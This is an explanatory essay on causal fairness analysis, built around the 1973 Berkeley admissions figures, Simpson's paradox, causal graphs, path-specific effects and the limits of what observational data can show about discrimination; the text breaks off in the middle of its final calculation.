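# Judging fairness from data: why causal paths need ethical and sociological judgement

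## The question, and the Berkeley admissions figures

Records of decisions about people often show one group faring worse than another, but they do not by themselves show whether the difference is unfair. Causal fairness analysis, a field that draws on statistics, computer science and philosophy, examines which causes lead from a person's sex or race to the decision, and which of those causes are objectionable. Its standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for the fall of 1973.

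Berkeley received about 15,000 applications for that quarter. Applicants withdrew some or moved them to another quarter, and 12,763 of the rest were complete enough for a decision, according to RDocumentation's *ucberk*, the notes to a copy of the data distributed with statistical software. Of these, 8,442 came from men and 4,321 from women. The university admitted about 44% of the men and about 35% of the women. The gap is roughly ten times its standard error, the size of fluctuation ordinarily expected from chance, so luck is not a serious explanation.

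The figures led to a study. They did not lead to a lawsuit, although retellings often include one and the claim appears in research papers such as *The quantification of Simpson’s paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory*.

### Department by department

Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell published that study in the journal *Science* in 1975. They started from the fact that departments at Berkeley chose their own graduate students. Anyone looking for bias in those decisions therefore has to start with the 101 departments and interdepartmental majors rather than the campus-wide percentages. The six largest departments received over a third of the applications. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a passage from their statistics textbook, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) call these six typical of the whole campus, except that the bias looks worse in them.

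| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

The fourteen-point gap between men's and women's admission rates in the bottom row looks damning, but no single department shows a disadvantage for women close to that size. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* gives the exact counts: the six departments together admitted 1,198 of 2,691 men and 557 of 1,835 women. Four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men, and in department A the difference was twenty points. Men had the higher rate in departments C and E, by about three and four points respectively.

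The explanation lies in where people applied. Departments A and B admitted nearly two thirds of all comers. Just over half of the men in the table applied to one of those two, and only 7% of the women did. A group's overall admission rate is an average of its rates in the separate departments, weighted by how many of its members applied to each:

P(admitted | sex) = Σ P(admitted | sex, department) × P(department | sex), summed over departments.

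The first factor describes a department's decisions on applicants of one sex, and the second describes only where those applicants applied. Women applied mostly to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex, which lowered women's overall admission rate even though the first factor was in their favour in some departments.

Two departments are enough to show the effect. Women did better in both, with department A admitting 82% of women and 62% of men, and department F admitting 7% of women and 6% of men. Yet together the two departments admitted 45% of men (534 of 1,198) and only 25% of women (113 of 449), because most of the men had applied to department A, which was easier to get into, and most of the women to department F. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. The arithmetic is consistent, but the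 result is troubling when people read each percentage as a measure of how the university treated women. That reading is a claim about causes, which the percentages alone cannot support.

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found much the same across the campus. Of the 85 departments in their analysis, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six admitted significantly fewer men. When they pooled the departments and adjusted for how hard each was to enter, women had a small but statistically significant advantage. They concluded that the admissions committees had on the whole been fair.

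They thought the gap went back to earlier stages of education. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) quotes their study's view that women had been "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward certain fields. Those fields were more crowded and less well funded, fewer of their students finished, and the jobs they led to were often worse.

This may well be true, but it did not come from the table, which records only each applicant's sex, the department and the decision. The table contains nothing about schooling or upbringing, and the departments appear only as letters, so a reader cannot tell which subjects they taught. One can infer the crowding from the rejection rates. For the rest, and above all for the word "shunted", Bickel and his colleagues drew on what they knew or believed about American society. Every number in the table would fit equally well if women simply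 liked the crowded subjects better, or if they had heard how the other departments treated women, so anyone choosing among these explanations has to rely on something other than the table.

### The same admissions as a graph

A causal graph shows possible causes, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The one below is from *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019), by the DeepMind researchers Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac, and represents an imaginary college much like Berkeley.

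```
Sex (A) ───────────────► Admission (Y) ◄─────── Qualifications (Q)
   │                          ▲
   │                          │
   └────► Department (D) ─────┘
```

(The variables *A* and *D* have nothing to do with the departments called A and D in the table.)

In this example, sex is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic that might be a basis for unfair treatment, and admission is the recorded outcome. A causal path is a chain of arrows, all pointing forward, from the sensitive attribute to the outcome. This graph has two causal paths. The direct path, *A* → *Y*, represents the possibility that a department treats two equally qualified applicants differently because of their sex. The other path, *A* → *D* → *Y*, runs through the choice of department. Sex influences where people apply, and where they apply influences whether they get in. Department is a mediator, a variable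 in the middle of a causal path.

Qualifications also influence admission, but they are not on a causal path from sex, because the graph has no arrow from sex to qualifications. Leaving out that arrow is a bold assumption. If women in 1973 needed better marks than men before they would consider applying to engineering, the women who applied would have been stronger candidates on average, and an equal admission rate would be a sign of discrimination against them. The Berkeley table doesn't include qualifications, so nobody can check the assumption.

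The graph also leaves out confounders. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them vary together even if neither causes the other. Chiappa and Isaac give the example of exercise and heart health, with age as the confounder. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of a population is young and half is old, and exercise has no effect on the heart. Of the young, 80% exercise and 90% have healthy hearts. Of the old, 20% exercise and 50% have healthy hearts. A researcher who only observes this population will find healthy hearts in 82% of those who exercise and 58% of those who don't, simply because most of the exercisers are young.

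Suppose the researcher could intervene instead, and make everybody exercise. Then 70% would have healthy hearts. If she stopped everybody from exercising, it would again be 70%. The two procedures differ in one term. With *x* for exercise, *h* for a healthy heart and *c* for age, they are

observing: P(*h* | *x*) = Σ P(*h* | *x*, *c*) × P(*c* | *x*)

intervening: P(*h* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*h* | *x*, *c*) × P(*c*)

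where each sum runs over the age groups, and "do" marks a value that somebody has set from outside. The observer averages over the ages of the people who happen to exercise. Intervening cuts the arrow from age to exercise, so the average runs over the ages of the whole population. Fairness questions are mostly of this second kind. They ask what would have happened to an applicant if one thing about the case had been different and the rest had stayed as it was.

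The Berkeley table contains only observational data. It records, for example, how the men and women who chose to apply to department A fared. An intervention would assign applicants to departments regardless of their wishes and then compare the decisions. If nothing besides sex influences both the choice of department and the decision, the two comparisons agree, and Bickel and his colleagues were right to read the rows of the table as evidence about the direct path. The statistician William Kruskal objected that another factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, could affect both where people apply and whether they get in. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) revive his objection and add another likely confounder, the technical skills that particular departments require. When they allow for a hidden confounder of this sort, they find that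 the figures for the six departments leave the fairness of the decisions "undecidable".

### Which paths are fair

Chiappa and Isaac's central claim is about what one could say about fairness if all this had gone well and everyone agreed on the graph.

They call the direct path "certainly an unfair one", but write that the path through department could be fair or unfair, depending on the circumstances. Rejecting women more often because of the departments they chose could be fair when judging the college's responsibility, but unfair when judging society's, if open or hidden discouragement kept women away from some departments. If the college lowered admission rates in the departments that women chose more often, the unfairness would lie in the path's second arrow, from department to admission.

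Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *Causal Bayesian Networks*, a plain-language version of the paper, turn these into three scenarios. The graph has the same arrows in each, coloured to show whether they are fair, unfair or partly unfair. In the first scenario, women apply voluntarily to departments with low acceptance rates, and the arrow from sex to department is fair. In the second, historical or cultural pressure pushes them towards these departments. The arrow from sex to department is then unfair, and the arrow from department to admission is partly unfair because it passes on the effect of the pressure. In the third, women choose freely but the college penalises applications to the departments they choose, so only the arrow from department to admission is unfair, and only partly.

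They conclude that deciding whether a path is fair requires "careful ethical and sociological considerations" and/or "might not be possible from a ...". The "and/or" is in the original, and it covers two questions that are better treated separately.

One question is whether we can learn from data which causal paths exist and how much influence runs along each. This is a question of fact, though it can be hard to answer. Measuring more variables or running an experiment would help. Sometimes the data at hand are enough, given assumptions that people on all sides accept. The phrase "might not be possible" is about right for this question.

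The other question is whether anything in the data marks a path as fair or unfair. Here "might" seems too cautious. Two people could accept every arrow and percentage in the first of the three scenarios, where the choices are voluntary, and still disagree about whether the path through department is fair. One could believe that a college owes applicants only an unbiased hearing in the department they choose, while the other believes that a public university ought to offer more places in the subjects women want to study. No cell of the table would change if either persuaded the other. Ten million more applicants would make the percentages more precise but would not resolve the disagreement.

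The scenarios also differ in their facts. A historian can document pressure on schoolgirls, and a college's budgets can show that it underfunded certain departments. This is why Chiappa and Isaac ask for sociology as well as ethics. Such facts lie outside the admissions records, but finding them can change a reasonable person's mind about the path. But after a historian has shown that the pressure was real, someone still has to judge whether a college that did not exert it is responsible for its effects. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* holds that one can still judge the Berkeley outcome unfair because of what shaped the choice of department, even with unbiased committees, and that going any further requires value judgements. Bickel and his colleagues had come close to this view when they cleared the committees of bias but also wrote that women had been "shunted".

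It is a judgement to call a path unfair, even in the easy case of sex directly influencing admission. Admissions figures alone can't show that it is wrong to treat equally qualified people differently because of their sex. In the plain-language version, Chiappa and Isaac say that the direct influence counts as unfair "for social and legal reasons", and agreement on those reasons is now so wide that the judgement is easy to overlook. A path can also be partly fair, which the paper mentions in a footnote but leaves aside for simplicity.

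The same applies to models trained on such records. Suppose a university trains a model that correctly predicts all of its past decisions. The model makes no errors for men or women, so it passes any test that requires equal error rates, but it also reproduces whatever the committees did wrong. Other tests, such as demographic parity (equal rates of positive predictions for each group) or calibration (the same prediction meaning the same chance of the outcome in each group), suit some patterns of causes and not others. Chiappa and Isaac criticise much of the research on fair machine learning for starting with these tests without examining the causes.

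A better way to judge an admissions process, or a predictor trained on its records, is to start by finding out how much the data can establish about the causes, and under which assumptions. The next step is to measure how much of the gap runs along each path. After that, one has to look outside the dataset to learn what a path such as the choice of department represents in people's lives, and then decide on ethical grounds whether influence along it is fair. Courts and health researchers have had to make this judgement in practice, and their answers are worth considering before making one's own. An objection from some philosophers and social scientists should also be considered at this stage. They doubt the whole procedure, because one may not be able to draw the arrows leaving "sex" or "race" without already taking a moral position. The choice of a statistical test for the predictor comes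 last.

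## What the data can and cannot settle about causes

A hypothetical department admits half of the women who apply and half of the men. It has received thousands of applications, so chance hardly matters, and its records contain only each applicant's sex and the decision. The same records could come from a fair department or from one that discriminates against women.

In the fair department, half of the applicants of each sex are strong. The committee admits 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones, without considering sex. In the biased department, half of the men and three quarters of the women are strong, perhaps because only confident women apply. The committee admits men and weak women at the same rates as the fair department, but it admits only 60% of strong women.

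| | Fair: women | Fair: men | Biased: women | Biased: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are strong | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Strong applicants admitted | 80% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Weak applicants admitted | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All applicants admitted | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The women's overall rate in the biased department is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50. If the committee had treated them like the men, their rate would have been 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65. The bias lowers the women's rate by fifteen percentage points, which exactly offsets the gain from their better qualifications. Swapping the sexes in this example gives a department biased against men that fits the same records. Another hundred thousand applications would not help anyone choose between these accounts, but a column for qualifications would, provided it measured strength equally well in both sexes.

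### When no column is missing

A dataset can contain every relevant variable and still fit opposite accounts of what causes what. Suppose an employer records the religion and education of 1,000 applicants and whether it hires each one.

| | Members of the religion | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Applicants with a degree | 150 | 350 |
| Graduates hired | 90 | 210 |
| Non-graduates hired | 70 | 30 |
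| Total hired | 160 (32%) | 240 (48%) |

The employer hires 60% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates, whatever their religion. Religion and hiring are therefore conditionally independent given education: for someone who already knows an applicant's education, religion is no further help in predicting the decision. Two graphs imply this pattern:

religion → education → hiring

religion ← education → hiring

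In the first graph, religion affects schooling, for instance because universities turn members away. In the second, schooling affects religion, because people tend to leave the faith at university. Either graph can reproduce the table exactly. The first requires the shares of members (30%) and others (70%) who get degrees, and the second requires the shares of graduates (30%) and non-graduates (70%) who are members. Both pairs of figures come from the same counts, since P(religion) × P(education | religion) and P(education) × P(religion | education) are two ways of writing the same joint probability.

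The graphs imply different effects of intervening on religion. Under the first, the employer would hire 32% of applicants if everyone had grown up in the religion and 48% if nobody had. Under the second, it would hire 40% in either case. Only the first graph contains a causal path from religion to hiring, so the question of whether such a path is fair arises only for that graph. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and no test of independence can distinguish them.

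Dates might rule out one direction of causation between religion and education. If the employer knew what religion each applicant had at age ten, it could rule out that a university education had caused it. Even then, a common cause, such as the region where the family lived, might explain why religion and education are correlated.

### Two lenders with identical scores

The same problem affects tests of predictors. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal error rates, which they called "equalized odds", as a fairness criterion and showed what such a criterion cannot detect. They call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the sensitive attribute, the recorded outcome and the prediction. Demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are all oblivious.

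Their argument uses two scenarios, which are easiest to picture as two lenders. Each applicant belongs to one of two equally large groups, *A* = 1 or *A* = −1, and either repays (*Y* = 1) or defaults (*Y* = −1).

The first lender sees each applicant's financial activity, *X*₂, which is related to the group only through repayment. Because the groups repay at different rates, the lender can predict better by also using the group, and the best score is *R* = *A* + *X*₂. Hardt and colleagues say this looks like "profiling". The second lender sees each applicant's wealth, *X*₃. Wealth differs between the groups, but repayment depends on wealth alone, so the best score is *R* = *X*₃ and the lender can ignore the group.

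Hardt and colleagues chose numbers that make the two scores indistinguishable:

- **First lender.** About 88% of group 1 repay and about 12% of group −1. Financial activity equals *Y* plus random noise from a bell curve of standard deviation 1. In group 1, the score *A* + *X*₂ therefore centres on 2 for those who repay and on 0 for those who default.
- **Second lender.** In group 1, wealth follows a bell curve centred on 2 for 88% of people and on 0 for the other 12%. In group −1 the centres are −2 for 88% and 0 for 12%. A person with wealth *x* repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2*x*)).

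The scores then have the same distribution within each group and carry the same information about repayment. For the first lender, the odds of repayment are e^(2*A*) before it sees the financial record, and the record multiplies them by e^(2*X*₂). The result is e^(2*R*), which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2*R*)), the second lender's formula. Both lenders must therefore get the same result, pass or fail, under any oblivious criterion.

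Both scores fail the test of equal error rates, and the remedy for both is to subtract *A*. For the first lender, this removes group membership from the decisions and goes back to the financial record. For the second, it introduces group membership by taking a point from everyone in one group and giving a point to everyone in the other, at equal wealth. Hardt and colleagues describe this as a form of "corrective discrimination".

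Since *X*₃ = *A* + *X*₂, a single dataset could contain all the columns and fit both scenarios. One therefore can't tell the scenarios apart by inspecting the features without also knowing what the columns mean and how the quantities in them arise.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, represented these scenarios as causal graphs. Someone marks certain variables, such as wealth, as acceptable carriers of influence from the sensitive attribute. A predictor shows "unresolved discrimination" if a causal path reaches it from the sensitive attribute without passing through one of these variables. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no purely statistical criterion can determine in general whether the best possible predictor shows unresolved discrimination, even when the acceptable variables are known. With wealth marked as acceptable,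 the first lender's score shows unresolved discrimination and the second lender's does not, even though the distributions are identical.

The qualification "in general" matters because one pair of examples is enough to prove the theorem, and this pair is unusual. Unlike the two religion graphs, the lenders' graphs are not Markov equivalent, and they match only because of the particular numbers. They violate an assumption called faithfulness, which says that variables are independent only when the graph requires it, never because separate influences happen to cancel. The biased department violates it too. Kilbertus and colleagues mention established conditions, including faithfulness, under which observational data can reveal unresolved discrimination.

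They reply that we should expect violations in predictors, because people build scores as exact functions of their inputs. This seems right for predictors. In human decisions, an exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, but a sample of ordinary size may be too small to distinguish it from a near cancellation, which would be unremarkable.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove a broader result in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they divide questions into three layers, which they associate with seeing, doing and imagining. The first includes how often women get in, the second what would happen if someone assigned applicants to departments, and the third whether a particular rejected woman would have got in if she had been a man. The causal hierarchy theorem states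 that all the answers on one layer almost never determine the answers on the layers above. "Almost never" means that exceptions are as rare among possible causal systems as hitting one particular number when drawing at random from a continuous range.

One of their invented examples shows how much the answers from different layers can differ. The survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a certain drug than among those who don't. Yet if everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The drug does harm on average, but doctors have been giving it to the patients who are more likely to benefit. A third-layer question is how many of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived if they had taken it. The answer is only about 2%. No experiment could establish that figure directly, because nobody can go back and give the drug to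 patients who have died.

The theorem rules out any method for working out the effects of interventions from observational data alone, without causal assumptions, however much data or computing power is available. Bareinboim and colleagues connect it with an old motto of the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, "no causes in, no causes out". The point is uncontroversial among specialists. In *Causal Inference*, a review of the field's three main frameworks, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) define the subject partly by its need for assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics.

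Causal knowledge is possible despite the theorem. Given a causal graph that people have good reason to accept, researchers can often calculate the effect of an intervention from observational data, as with the exercise and heart figures. An experiment yields second-layer facts directly. Some graphs are also still better than others, because data can contradict a graph even when they cannot prove one.

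An example in Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) illustrates this, although they use it to make a different point. They describe two imaginary universities that each admit men at a rate 14 percentage points higher than women. At the first, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science, and the committees ignore sex, admitting 80% of science applicants and 10% of arts applicants. At the second, men and women apply to science at the same rates as at the first, but the committees ignore department and admit 24% of men and 10% of women. Plečko and Bareinboim correctly conclude that the gap alone is not enough to identify which path produced it. However, admission rates by department would distinguish the two universities. So would the overall rates for men and women, which are 59% and 45% at the first and 24% and 10% at the second.

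### Testing the Berkeley figures

Bhadane and colleagues' test of the real Berkeley figures relies on the same kind of contradiction. Their definition of fairness requires only that sex have no direct influence on the decision, so influence through the choice of department does not count against the university.

In the usual graph, sex affects department, both may affect admission, and there are no confounders. If there is no direct arrow from sex to admission, the two must be conditionally independent given department, so men and women who apply to the same department must have the same chance of admission, apart from random variation. If an analyst finds strong evidence that they don't, the direct arrow exists and the process is unfair in this sense.

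Sex can affect admission even when the two are independent in the data. Bhadane and colleagues give an example that amounts to the following. A university has two departments and tosses a fair coin for each applicant. On heads, it admits men to the first department and women to the second, and on tails it admits everyone else. Every applicant has a 50% chance, so sex and admission are independent in both departments. But sex makes a difference in every case, since each rejected woman would have been admitted on the same toss if she had been a man. One may doubt that this wrongs anybody. The scheme is fair if fairness depends only on the probabilities of admission. If fairness requires that there be no causal arrow from sex to admission, or that each decision stay the same if the applicant's sex were different, the scheme is unfair, and the admission records would not reveal that unfairness.

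In a second example, every applicant to a university is a man, so its records cannot show how it would treat a woman. A more common problem is small numbers. A department with few female applicants could treat them quite differently from men without leaving clear evidence. Failing to reject independence therefore does not settle whether admissions are fair.

Bhadane and colleagues read the 1975 study by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell as a case of failing to reject the null hypothesis. Data from the six largest departments make that reading harder to defend. In department A, the women's admission rate was twenty percentage points higher than the men's, a difference of about four standard errors. If there was no confounding, department A treated the sexes differently, in favour of women.

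Confounding can also make admission rates differ between men and women within a department. Suppose technical skill influences both where people apply and whether they get in. Even if skill is equally common in both sexes overall, it may not be among the applicants to one department. If men apply to department A whatever their skill, and women apply only when they are highly skilled, a committee that ignores sex will admit women at a higher rate. Unequal rates within a department therefore don't prove unfairness if hidden causes like this are possible.

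A weaker test remains. Assume that sex has no direct influence on the decision and that the hidden cause is unrelated to sex. Each person then has a fixed result waiting in department C: some would get in if they applied there, and the rest would not. Both types are as common among men as among women. The share of men, or of women, who apply to C and get in cannot be larger than the first type, and the share who apply and fail cannot be larger than the second. Together the two types make up 100% of people. So for every department *d*,

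(the larger of the two sexes' values of P(*d*, admitted | sex)) + (the larger of the two sexes' values of P(*d*, rejected | sex)) ≤ 1.

These are Pearl's instrumental-variable inequalities. If the data violate any of them, the process is unfair under these assumptions. Bhadane and colleagues prove that if the data satisfy them all, some model without the direct arrow fits the data exactly, so the data cannot show whether the process is fair. They drew a million sets of probabilities from the range that the Berkeley data support, and every set satisfied the inequalities.

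That result was inevitable given where people applied. Of the applicants to the six departments, 12% of the men and 32% of the women chose department C. If C had admitted every man and rejected every woman, its sum would have been 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44, far below 1, and no other department could have reached even that. No set of admission decisions could therefore have violated the inequalities, however blatant the discrimination. "Undecidable" is the correct conclusion under these assumptions, but it would have been the conclusion for any university with this pattern of applications, because the assumptions put no limit on the strength of the hidden cause.

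### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis is a compromise between assuming no confounding and allowing any amount of it. The analyst calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion, then judges whether a cause that strong is plausible.

Department A provides a simple example. Suppose its committee ignored sex and the whole twenty-point difference arose because more of the women were strong applicants. Then

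difference in admission rates = (share of women who are strong − share of men who are strong) × (admission rate of the strong − admission rate of the weak).

The last factor cannot exceed 100 points, so strong applicants must have been at least 20 points more common among the women. If the department admitted 90% of strong applicants and 40% of weak ones, then 84% of the women and 44% of the men must have been strong, a gap of 40 points. That isn't absurd, given that only 108 of the 933 applicants were women, but judging whether it is plausible would take someone who knew what discouraged women from applying to department A in 1973. The calculation turns a vague worry about confounding into a claim that people can investigate, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

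Researchers have developed more general versions for fairness. *The fragility of fairness* (Fawkes, Fishman and colleagues, 2024) shows that conclusions about fairness can be sensitive to assumptions about unobserved confounders. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) cites this paper in discussing how institutions should handle uncertain causal claims. *Causal fairness under unobserved confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2024) offers a method for prediction models. Bhadane and colleagues point out that this method deals with hidden causes that affect the sensitive attribute. It would not settle the Berkeley dispute, because Kruskal's objection concerned a hidden cause of both department and admission.

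### Letting an algorithm draw the graph

In the methods described so far, someone proposes a graph and then compares it with the data. Causal discovery algorithms instead try to infer the graph from the data, and three of them are widely used.

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by linking every variable to every other. It removes the link between two variables if they are independent, either overall or given some of the others. On the religion data it would remove the link between religion and hiring, because the two are independent given education, and keep the other two links. It then checks for a pattern that reveals the direction of the links. If religion and hiring were unrelated overall but became related among people with the same education, both arrows would have to point into education. The employer's data show the opposite pattern, so a careful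 version of PC leaves both links without arrowheads.

PC assumes faithfulness and that no hidden variable causes two of the measured ones. Fast Causal Inference, or FCI, drops the second assumption, so it must leave more links partly or wholly without direction, since any of them might reflect a hidden common cause. Greedy Equivalence Search, or GES, scores candidate graphs instead of running a series of independence tests. The score rewards fit and penalises extra arrows. GES adds arrows as long as the score improves, then removes arrows as long as that improves it.

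If all their assumptions hold and the data are unlimited, PC and GES should arrive at the same set of equivalent graphs. With finite samples, a mistaken independence test early in PC can cause errors in later steps, while GES may omit a weak arrow because the gain in fit doesn't outweigh the penalty for adding it. Social data nearly always involve hidden causes, which lead to errors in both algorithms, though not necessarily the same ones.

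Zanna and colleagues ran all three on UCI Adult, a standard dataset in fairness research that records people's education, work and demographic details and whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. They looked for causal paths from race, sex, age and marital status to income.

- PC found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths, through variables such as marital status, type of employer and weekly hours.
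- GES found a much sparser graph. It kept a direct path from sex to income but had no path at all from race.
- FCI gave only one fully directed path from any of the four attributes, and it ran from marital status.

No path from a sensitive attribute to income was fully directed in all three graphs. The graphs conflict little on sex, since PC and GES both find a direct arrow from sex to income and FCI leaves the question open because it makes fewer assumptions. The results for race are more worrying, because an auditor who ran only GES might report that race has no effect on income. GES showed only that it found no path among these variables under its own assumptions, and the dataset has no columns for discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to good schools.

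An earlier study by two of the same researchers shows how widely the results can vary. In *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, Zanna and Sano (2025) counted the paths from sex, age and race to income in graphs produced by different methods. Some of these methods query the language model GPT-4 about which variables cause which.

| Method | Direct paths | Indirect paths | Estimated total effect |
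|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 1 | 32 | 0.386 |
| GES | 2 | 5 | 0.214 |
| GPT-4, asked about every pair of variables | 3 | 401 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4, asked about one variable at a time | 0 | 11 | 0.0001 |
| Zanna and Sano's method, combining GPT-4 with statistics | 1 | 0 | 0.008 |

Nobody knows the true graph for income, so the table cannot show which method came closest. Zanna and Sano also tried the methods on a simulated medical network whose 25 arrows are known. PC recovered about a quarter of them, and roughly three in four of the arrows it drew were wrong. Their own method recovered just under half. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may do much better. But a language model's answers come from what people have written about race, sex and income, so they add causal assumptions from outside the data. Those assumptions may be good, but they need checking like any others.

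Other researchers accept that the graph will be imperfect and study what that means for fairness. Zanna and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, *Counterfactual fairness with imperfect causal graphs* by Su and colleagues and *Counterfactual fairness with graph uncertainty* by Valério and colleagues. Both examine whether a decision would stay the same if a person's sensitive attribute were different, without assuming that any one graph is correct.

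### Reporting an uncertain graph

Zanna and colleagues are less concerned with improving the algorithms than with what happens to their results. An analyst writes that no path from race appeared under a certain specification. A manager summarises this as "race does not affect the outcome", and the company treats the matter as closed. They call the remedy causal humility, and it has four requirements:

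1. Analysts disclose the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion.
2. The claim stays open to challenge wherever defensible alternative graphs or interpretations would lead to a different one.
3. "Unresolved" counts as a legitimate finding. Analysts say what is unresolved, why it matters and what evidence might help.
4. The authority of a claim, and the action based on it, stay in proportion to the evidence.

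To put this into practice, they propose a Causal Card, a short document that accompanies a fairness assessment. It records the decision and the exact claim, the graphs considered, the main assumptions and omissions, whether the finding holds up under alternatives, the claim's status, and what the institution did in response. The status can be stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and it applies to a single claim rather than a whole graph. The card for the income data lists the status as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved".

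A card for department A at Berkeley might include three statements: the department favoured women if there was no confounding; this claim fails if strong applicants were sufficiently more common among the women than among the men; and the table doesn't record how strong applicants were. These statements would be more useful than a verdict of "biased" or "undecidable".

Zanna and colleagues acknowledge the proposal's main weaknesses. They have not tested whether auditors or managers would use the cards well. They also have no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible enough to count, so a company that wants to avoid changing its system can always find another graph under which the evidence is unclear. The fourth requirement offers some protection, since they say that uncertainty about serious discrimination may justify extra precaution, but an institution must still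 decide how serious the possible discrimination has to be.

### Which doubts more data would remove

More rows of data reduce the uncertainty due to chance. Department B at Berkeley had only 25 female applicants, so their admission rate could easily have been nine points higher or lower by chance. Several more years of records would help, if the department's practices stayed the same. More rows also make independence tests more reliable, which removes some of the disagreement between PC and GES.

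Other doubts require different information. A column for qualifications would distinguish the fair department from the biased one, and dates could rule out one of the religion graphs. A university could also look up an applicant's state of residence, Kruskal's example of a confounder. But no number of extra columns can show that every confounder has been measured. Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researcher sets the suspected cause, for example by sending employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

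Even a perfect experiment leaves some third-layer questions open. At the university that tosses coins, an experimenter who randomly changed the sex stated on applications would find the same 50% admission rate for both sexes. The rate would not show that sex had changed the decision in every case, which someone could learn only by reading the committee's rules.

People can also disagree about what a variable means, however much data they have. Zanna and colleagues note that education may count as a legitimate qualification in one account and as a sign of accumulated disadvantage in another.

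## Measuring how much of a gap runs along each path

If everyone accepts the Berkeley graph, with its direct path and its path through department, and agrees that nothing confounds either path, one can ask how much of the fourteen-point gap in the six departments runs along each.

To measure how much of a gap runs along each path, researchers imagine that an applicant's sex changes on one path and stays the same on the other. Suppose a man applies to the department he prefers, and somebody replaces his name with a woman's before the committee reads the application. This changes his sex on the direct path but not on the path through department.

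### Direct and indirect effects

Write *Y*(*s*, *D*(*t*)) for the decision when the committee treats the applicant as someone of sex *s*, and the applicant has applied wherever he or she would have applied as someone of sex *t*. The decision on the man with the changed name is *Y*(woman, *D*(man)). If E stands for the average over all applicants, which here is simply the share admitted, the effects of being a woman rather than a man are:

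| Effect | Formula | What stays as it would be for a man |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[*Y*(woman, *D*(woman))] − E[*Y*(man, *D*(man))] | Nothing |
| Direct | E[*Y*(woman, *D*(man))] − E[*Y*(man, *D*(man))] | Where the applicant applies |
| Indirect | E[*Y*(man, *D*(woman))] − E[*Y*(man, *D*(man))] | How the committee treats the applicant |

Path-specific effects extend the idea to graphs with more paths. The analyst changes the sensitive attribute along a chosen group of causal paths, keeps its old value along the others, and compares the outcome with what it would be if every path kept the old value. Judea Pearl published these definitions in 2001. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, credits many of the ideas behind them to a 1992 paper by James Robins and Sander Greenland.

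One could also send every applicant to the same department and then change the sex that the committee sees. This gives a separate "controlled" direct effect for each department. At Berkeley it is about +20 points for department A and −3 for department C, and neither figure describes the university as a whole. The direct effect in the table doesn't require picking a department, because each applicant stays in the one he or she would have chosen as a man.

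### When the effects add up

Path effects are simplest in a linear model, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise that averages zero. Take an invented employer, with *A* = 1 for women and *A* = 0 for men, and pay in thousands of dollars. Leaving out the noise,

experience = 10 − 2*A*

grade = 1 + 0.3 × experience − 0.5*A*

pay = 20 + 1 × experience + 4 × grade − 1*A*

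The effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows.

| Path | Coefficients | Effect on pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sex → pay | −1 | −1.0 |
| Sex → experience → pay | −2 × 1 | −2.0 |
| Sex → grade → pay | −0.5 × 4 | −2.0 |
| Sex → experience → grade → pay | −2 × 0.3 × 4 | −2.4 |
| All paths | | −7.4 |

Men earn $46,000 on average and women $38,600, so the four effects add up to the whole $7,400 gap. Chiappa and Isaac derive the same rule for any group of paths in a linear model, which is to multiply the coefficients along each path and add the products. Someone who thought only experience could fairly affect pay would add the first and third rows and report an unfair gap of $3,000.

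The rule requires that the causes don't interact. In this company, a year of experience adds the same amount for a woman as for a man, and being a woman subtracts the same amount at every grade. At Berkeley, by contrast, being a woman went with a higher chance of admission in some departments and a lower chance in others.

### The calculation for Berkeley

If there is no confounding, the share admitted in each imagined case is

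E[*Y*(*s*, *D*(*t*))] = Σ P(admitted | *s*, department) × P(department | *t*), summed over departments.

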